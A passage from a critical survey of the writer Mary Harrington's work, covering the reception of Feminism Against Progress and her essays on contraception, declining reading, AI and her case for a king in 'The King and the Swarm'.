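Most of the links are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. To show that refusing the pill makes men more responsible, Harrington told her audience about a single couple. The young woman had read the book and warned her boyfriend that she might stop taking the pill and would not have an abortion. He had been living with his wealthy parents and dabbling in hobbies, but then started looking for a better job and a home. Turner counters that casual sex always happened, but used to end in "shotgun weddings or illegal clinics". The weddings partly support Harrington, since they made men face the consequences too, but the clinics do not. Turner also cites the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger,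 who wrote in 1919 about women in the slums worn out by a pregnancy every year. Many of those women were wives, and fear of another child had not enabled them to refuse sex.

Harrington separately objects to the pill's effects on the women who take it. She came off it in her early twenties and felt much better, and she says younger women describe coming off it as a change of personality. She also argues that its hormones harm fish.

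Klemperer and Jones reply that a woman can accept the medical complaint without drawing any conclusions about sex or marriage. They agree that the pill can have serious side effects, from weight changes to psychosis, and that doctors too often ignore them. They deny that this makes casual sex wrong, or means that men and women would get on better if every encounter might lead to a child. They also accuse Harrington of "deliberate ignorance" about the many other kinds of contraception women can choose.

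*Feminism Against Progress* criticises the pill both for its hormonal side effects and for making sex less consequential, which Harrington connects to changes in courtship and marriage. The side effects, however bad, cannot support her argument about courtship and marriage. A copper coil contains no hormones and prevents pregnancy at least as reliably as the pill, so a woman who switches to one avoids the hormones without making sex any more consequential. Harrington would probably answer that the two complaints belong together, because in both cases women are treating their own fertility as a fault to fix. That answer helps only if the reader already agrees with her about bodies and technology.

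Brown also objected that Harrington blames vast, impersonal changes for the state of relations between the sexes, yet expects individual women to reverse them by choice. Harrington replied that small, committed groups can change a great deal if they have enough status. It would make little difference if unpopular women gave up the pill, she said, but it would be another matter "if all the hot girls do". Nearly all the utopian communities founded between the world wars failed, she added, but many of their ideas were commonplace by the 1960s. This is a reasonable account of how fashions spread, but it gives ideas and prestige far more power than they have in the first half of her book.

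### Reception

Reviewers generally preferred Harrington's account of the problems to her solutions. Suzanne Moore, in the Telegraph, found her "annoyingly brilliant", and Turner thought the book exhilarating, though she said it overstated problems and "under-thinks solutions". Klemperer and Jones were harsher, calling it a damp squib, muddled and less sharp than her columns. They complained that she offered only advice about how to live, with no programme for society as a whole. In June 2023 The Atlantic published Helen Lewis's article on the wider group, "The Feminists Insisting That Women Are Built Differently".

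*Going, Gone*, in Fairer Disputations, the magazine of Harrington's allies, makes a similar complaint about her remedies. It praises her as a sharp diagnostician but says that anyone proposing a new way forward should explain what people are to do and how it would spread. The American Conservative's *Feminism Toward Peace* (2023) disagrees, finding "more substance than mere criticism". Harrington had partly conceded the complaint in Washington, though her three proposals are at least definite enough to follow. They need no new law or public money, which is surprising because two years earlier she had asked the state to protect families from the market.

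Schliesser's objection seems to me more serious. The book is supposed to be about the women whom progress has left behind, but he finds that it offers them no programme. Working from home suits people who work on laptops, as Harrington acknowledges when she writes that the split between home and work is blurring "for knowledge workers at least". Cleaners and care workers can't do their jobs from home, so they would get little from this part of the plan. In her later interview, Harrington still placed her hopes in remote work, but added that women do not all have the same interests and that many mothers end up with three careers over a lifetime instead of one.

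McBain asked who decides what those interests are. She had lived for years in the Middle East, where sex has consequences, marriages are hard to leave and motherhood is respected. Many women there were happy if their husbands were decent men, but they had less freedom to choose a different life. Harrington answered that there are "no universal solutions" and that she goes back and forth herself. McBain wondered whether it was still feminism for Harrington to tell women that she understood their interests better than they did. Harrington replied that nobody had to listen to her and that she was trying to correct an imbalance.

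One reason she gave, which is easy to miss in the book, is that she expects the world to become poorer. She fears that women whose freedom depends on washing machines and formula milk will leave their daughters with beliefs that no longer work. Readers who share her expectation are more likely to find her remedy proportionate.

The book also exposed a division among feminists who reject the idea that people can change sex. Klemperer and Jones point out that some want to abolish the social rules attached to being male or female, while others, mostly conservatives, want to keep them. Contributors to The Radical Notion, a radical feminist magazine, accused Harrington and writers like her of trying to capture feminism for the defenders of patriarchy. Harrington doesn't deny the disagreement, but she thinks feminists and Christians can oppose the same technologies for different reasons.

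The Georgia Room in Manhattan was due to host the book's American launch on 26 April 2023, sponsored by Compact magazine and First Things, but cancelled after critical comments on social media. Harrington wrote in Compact's *i was canceled for saying sex is real* that the venue objected to a tweet in which she had called people who perform gender reassignment surgery on children "butchers", and more broadly to her views on sex differences. She stood by the tweet, said that New York was giving up free debate for orthodoxy, and promised to hold the launch elsewhere. The venue had not replied to a request for comment when The Christian Post published *NYC venue cancels event with a feminist writer*.

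More than three years after the book was published, Kaja Kröger criticized Harrington in the left-wing magazine Jacobin. Her article, *Reactionary Feminists Offer Bad Solutions to Real Problems* (2026), also discusses Louise Perry, who wrote *The Case Against the Sexual Revolution* (2022). Kröger agrees with them that consent cannot be the whole of sexual ethics, and that the left has been too quick to treat any sexual morality as an attack on women. But she thinks they dress up conservative advice in Marxist language, and that "biological fatalism" spoils their analysis.

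Harrington answers the charge of fatalism by arguing that sex differences are permanent but their consequences vary with technology and culture. Most of her history supports this, since the weaver and the factory hand have the same body but very different lives. Her argument about the pill, however, works only if men and women keep wanting different things from sex regardless of circumstances, and she asserts this more often than she demonstrates it.

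*Going, Gone* raises a different doubt, about whether Harrington focused on the right technology. It argues that contraception, abortion and gender medicine are symptoms of a larger and less deliberate change, the rise of digital minds, and that nobody will have decades to adapt to one technology before the next arrives. Harrington was closer to this view than *Feminism Against Progress* suggests. She had told Morello that the American republic was dying and an American empire was only beginning, and that its Caesar would be "an artificial intelligence".

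## "The King and the Swarm" and the writing on AI, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Harrington wrote about it for UnHerd two weeks later. Harrington (2022) said that she had spent fifteen years writing press releases, white papers and corporate blogs, and that a machine could now do most of that work passably. She expected some commercial writers to end up checking the machines' facts and others to look for rich patrons, as writers had for most of history.

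Her larger subject was authority. She argued that print had made authors the guardians of a common culture, but that nobody can read as fast as a machine that summarises a century of books on request, so power would pass to whoever decides what the machine may output. She called this "catechising the bots", a phrase borrowed from the writer James Poulos. Her example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting Nazi messages within a day. She called those who do the catechising "cyborg theologians", a few months before her book introduced "cyborg theocracy" to a wider public.

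Harrington expected human writers to be left with jokes, hints and forbidden opinions. "The machine still can't meme," she wrote, and hoped it never would. Later chatbots could joke, and would play a crank or a partisan if asked, so her distinction between bland machines and unruly people soon stopped being accurate. Her prediction of a fight over how companies train chatbots has held up better.

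In the same column she named two sides in a coming political argument. "Caesarists" trust the judgement of individual human beings, bias and all, while "Swarmists" trust the combined verdict of the machine. She returned to the contrast in her column *Donald Trump is the end of hilarity* (2025), published two days after Trump's second inauguration. She wrote that elites in the Covid years had believed they could decide what was real and enforce it by declaration and censorship, whereas Trump, whatever his flaws, was "irreducibly real and human". That summer she turned the contrast into a theory of history in two essays published within weeks of each other.

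### "Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good"

In July 2025 the New York Times published Harrington's essay *Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good*, about what phones do to reading. Within three weeks the Oman Observer had reprinted it and Uvencio Blanco had summarised it for a chess website. Harrington begins with her Waldorf school, whose warnings about television she resented as a child and now thinks were probably right. She has to put her phone in a drawer or another room to concentrate for more than a few minutes.

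Her argument starts from the fact that people have to learn to read long books. Maryanne Wolf, a scholar of literacy, has shown that this learning changes the brain, enlarging vocabulary and training concentration and step-by-step reasoning. Harrington and the writers she draws on call the resulting habit deep literacy. Phones train people to skim, spot patterns and hop from one text to the next, because every app competes for their attention.

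Harrington then compares screens to junk food. When cheap, addictive snacks became available everywhere, people with money and time mostly learned to resist them, and obesity became a disease of the poor. She expects a similar divide in reading, in which a small class keeps the ability to follow a long argument and everyone else becomes "effectively post-literate". Bill Gates and Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, have talked about limiting their children's screen time, and some rich parents make nannies sign "no phone" contracts. A Waldorf school in Silicon Valley that restricts devices charges $34,000 a year for young children.

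She thinks democracy would suffer because voters who cannot follow policy are easy to sideline. The winners would be oligarchs who are good at social media and "demagogues skilled at code-switching" between the languages of policy and memes, rather than the left or the right in particular.

### The evidence on reading and AI

Both essays rely on a March 2025 Financial Times article by John Burn-Murdoch. He combined scores from international tests of fifteen-year-olds, which peaked around 2012, with the OECD's survey of adult skills and a long-running American survey in which more and more teenagers report trouble concentrating. Harrington told readers of First Things that verbal and numerical reasoning were "collapsing" across the world. The adult figures are less dramatic. Over about a decade, literacy fell significantly in eleven countries and rose only in Finland and Denmark, but numeracy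 rose in eight. Harrington was more careful in the Times, where she said that literacy had levelled off and begun to decline.

Later research gives her class argument some support. In August 2025 Jessica Bone and colleagues published an analysis of time diaries from about 236,000 Americans. The share who read for pleasure on a given day fell from a peak of 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, and the gaps between richer and poorer people, and between graduates and others, widened. But the peak came three years before the first iPhone, so smartphones can't be the whole cause.

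Harrington also counted readers on a flight from San Francisco to Boston. About 10% of the passengers were reading books or ebooks, and the rest were watching videos or scrolling. She calls this an anecdote but uses it to suggest that deep literacy may shrink to roughly its level before print. A count from one flight can't support that, since it leaves out everything the passengers read at home.

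On AI, she cites a study by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of its use. People who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more. Harrington correctly describes this as a correlation, but she introduces it with the suspicion that relying on AI "atrophies the capacity to think". The researchers did not test anyone's thinking or follow anyone over time, so they could not have observed a decline in that capacity. People may simply check less when they expect the answer to be right.

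An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, also published in 2025, is better evidence for her view. It involved nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom had a chatbot for maths practice. Those using a standard version solved 48% more practice problems correctly than classmates who had no chatbot, but scored 17% worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this loss. So AI can leave people worse at thinking for themselves, as Harrington fears, but much depends on its design.

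### From the printing press to the swarm

Harrington's *The King and the Swarm*, published in the August/September 2025 issue of First Things, criticises Whig history, the historian Herbert Butterfield's name for history told as steady progress towards modern freedom. Harrington thinks the internet is reversing the changes that this kind of history celebrates, whereas early enthusiasts for the internet expected it to extend them by giving everyone a voice. She calls the digital revolution a "putsch", because believers in progress keep the word "revolution" for upheavals they approve of.

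Harrington begins with the Middle Ages, when educated Christians saw the world as a hierarchy ordered by God. They thought a king related to his people as Christ did to the Church and the head did to the body. This view drew on Aristotle's idea of formal cause, the form or pattern that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. A house's matter is its bricks, and its formal cause is the plan that makes them a house rather than a heap. A thing also had a final cause, its purpose.

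Harrington argues that print broke up this picture by multiplying readers as well as books. She relies on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein and on Walter Ong, a literary scholar who thought writing had changed human consciousness more than any other invention. Reading alone and in silence made people more analytical and inward, so they grew less willing to accept a priest's word about God or a king's about government. In her view, James I claimed a divine right to rule because the public was already losing faith in kings. John Milton defended free-thinking readers in *Areopagitica* and then defended the execution of James's son, Charles I. Meanwhile, scientists gave up formal and final causes and came to see matter as a collection of what Isaac Newton called "solid, massy, hard, impenetrable, movable particles". Harrington calls this the most democratic picture of reality imaginable.

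She admits that the account is simplistic. Historians widely accept that print helped the Reformation spread, but her link between independent readers and independent atoms is more of a resemblance than an explanation. Greek philosophers described the world as made of atoms some 1,900 years before Gutenberg.

Harrington then applies this argument to democracy. She takes from the political scientist Adam Garfinkle the idea that deep reading made Americans capable of governing themselves, and she thinks mass democracy ended at the moment it began. In her account, long-form reading peaked in the late nineteenth century, just before most adults got the vote. Radio and television then arrived along with the new voters, and governments used them more for propaganda than for debate. Electronic media brought back habits of mind typical of cultures without writing, such as caring less about analysis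 and factual accuracy, which Ong called secondary orality. Officials and international bodies quietly took over more of the decisions, and elections became a way of applauding what they had decided.

The rest of the argument depends on this link, and twentieth-century history is hard to reconcile with it. India held its first general election in 1951 and 1952, when fewer than one adult in five could read, and has been a democracy for nearly all the time since. Germany was among the most literate countries in the world when its democracy collapsed in 1933. Deep reading may well help voters, but it has been neither necessary for democracy nor enough to protect it. Harrington's dates are also hard to explain. If mass democracy died with the arrival of radio, then the countries she has in mind have lived for a century under whatever replaced it, and it's unclear why smartphones should end that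 now.

Harrington thinks digital media change how people think rather than simply making them stupid. Faced with endless fragments, people stop following arguments and start looking for patterns, which she believes revives a medieval sense that things have natures and purposes. She expects such people to be readier to accept facts as given, including differences in sex and power.

There is little evidence for this part of Harrington's argument. She cites her own observation and a teacher who told the economist Tyler Cowen that students had become worse at reading a text from start to finish but better at finding links between texts. Even if that is generally true, people who see patterns quickly will also see some that aren't there. Harrington lists moral panics among the products of digital culture, but she says the same public "intuits, correctly" that its government is a sham.

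Harrington calls this kind of government the swarm, meaning dispersed officials, procedures and machines with no identifiable person in charge. Its theorists include Benjamin Bratton, who called after Covid for a planet-wide technical order that no individual would run. Her main example is Joe Biden's presidency, in which, she says, a swarm of bureaucrats drafted decrees and staged appearances around a man in mental decline. She rejects the swarm's claim to express the people's wishes from the bottom up, arguing that even bees don't work like that. They swarm because of their nature, or formal cause, which exists before any particular hive. In her view, a swarm of officials must also have some ordering principle, and people can tell that it isn't "We the People".

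The bee analogy works against Harrington's recommendation of a king. The biologist Thomas Seeley has shown that when honeybees look for a new home, several hundred scouts inspect the sites and compete for support by dancing, and the queen has no part in the decision. Bees may well share a nature, but that nature doesn't give them a ruler. The Biden example has a similar problem. Voters disliked his administration and replaced it in 2024 by the ordinary democratic method that Harrington thinks has stopped working.

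### The case for a king

Harrington concludes that a king "may be our least bad option", though she says formal monarchy isn't the only answer. She argues that modern constitutions treat rulers and ruled as adversaries, which is safe as long as the ruled can vote the rulers out. Officials inherited this assumption, but nobody can vote them out. A dictator would only replace many adversaries with one, whereas a king, in Harrington's sense, is a friend to his people as Thomas Aquinas understood friendship: he studies the common good, and his subjects can see that they benefit. She thinks voters are drawn to Trump because they sense an affection in him that a bureaucracy can't feel.

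Harrington's nearest living example of such a ruler is Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, who has called himself a "Philosopher King" on X. He combines harsh policing with enthusiasm for technology, cares little for procedure, and publishes images of himself that remind her of royal processions. She admires his ability to switch between the rational language of policy and the symbolic language of the internet. In her view, a ruler who can "code-switch" like this could act as the head of the swarm, or its formal cause.

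Only weeks earlier, in the Times, Harrington had treated code-switching between policy and memes as the demagogue's special skill. She presumably thinks that friendship makes the difference, but her only test for telling a friend from a good performer is that friendship is hard to fake online for long. Bukele is a hard case for her. He is very popular, and murders have fallen steeply. But he has governed since March 2022 under emergency powers, which the police have used to arrest more than 80,000 people, many without real evidence according to human rights groups. At the end of July 2025 his party's legislators abolished presidential term limits, which may leave Salvadorans with little recourse if they stop regarding him as a friend.

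"The King and the Swarm" ends with a discussion of AI. Harrington expects AI agents to replace much of the administrative class, but warns classical liberals that this will not bring small government. She foresees big government run on big data, by machines even less accountable and less capable of friendship than the officials they replace. She drops her earlier "may be" and argues that if this happens, as she thinks it will, a king becomes "not only possible but urgently necessary", because only a human ruler has a head capable of prudence and a heart capable of friendship. She had once told Sebastian Morello that America's coming Caesar would be an artificial intelligence, but here she wants a human Caesar to govern the machines.

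"The King and the Swarm" is about what AI does to people's minds and to the way they are governed. It assumes that the machines will obey whoever is at the top. Harrington says almost nothing about whether they would, though many AI researchers worry that advanced systems might pursue goals of their own and escape human control.

If they do obey, her remedy looks more dangerous. Kings and dictators have always needed clerks, tax collectors and soldiers, who could delay, leak or refuse. They belong to the bureaucracy that Harrington expects AI to abolish. A ruler whose orders go straight to machines would be free of one of the oldest limits on tyranny, and she proposes no other limit in the essay.

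### Princes and friends

Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar and a Christian, wrote the sharpest reply, a blog post called *rescue me, O Leviathan*. He reads the essay as a longing for an authoritarian who will tell people how to be happy, and sums up its reasoning as the proverb that desperate times require desperate measures. He says writers of the 1940s knew that temptation well. W. H. Auden's characters in *The Age of Anxiety* mourn a lost "colossal father" because they don't believe they can save themselves. In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, the alien Overlords arrive with children sitting trustfully on their arms, and the human race ends under their rule. Jacobs writes that "the powerful love and recognize only power" and quotes the Bible's advice not to trust in princes.

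He is a little unfair to her, since he passes over the distinction between a king and a dictator, which is the nearest thing she has to an answer. But the distinction only describes the ruler she hopes for, not how to find him or what to do when he or his heir turns out to be something else. Harrington mentions that medieval thinkers wrote at length about how to prevent tyranny, but she takes from them the ideal of friendship, which is no help against a ruler who doesn't live up to it.

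Gene Veith, a Lutheran writer who has often found her work useful, presses this point in *Advanced Technology Makes Us More Primitive*, a December 2025 post for the religion site Patheos. He can't think of many kings as friendly as Harrington requires. He thinks most were bad and there was no good way to replace them, so voting was a better way to get friendly politicians.

Veith also doubts that the internet leads back to the Middle Ages. He notes that medieval theologians were highly literate and "rationalistic to a fault", and he thinks electronic media lead further back, to the warring tribes that followed the fall of Rome. This objection is stronger than the complaint about kings, because formal cause reached medieval Europe through men like Aquinas, who spent their lives on long and difficult books. If phones destroy that kind of reading, it is hard to see how they could bring back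 the philosophy that came out of it.

### The Washington lecture and the second book

Harrington discussed the essay with Rusty Reno, the editor of First Things, in *Politics After Literacy*, an episode of the magazine's podcast The Editor's Desk. She then gave the magazine's 2026 lecture in Washington, and First Things released the recording as *Our Crisis is Metaphysical*. The title fits the essay's claim that the trouble with modern government began when people stopped believing in natures and purposes.

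Swift Press will publish her second book, also called *The King and the Swarm*. According to the publisher, Harrington argues that the Singularity, here meaning the moment when people merge with their machines, has already happened. In this account, the merger came about through a worldwide mesh of digital sensors, almost certainly including a phone in the reader's pocket, and has reshaped politics, sex, family and consciousness. Futurists usually mean something more drastic by the word, but Harrington made a similar argument when she dated transhumanism to the contraceptive pill. Swift first announced the book for 11 March 2027 and now lists it for 3 June.
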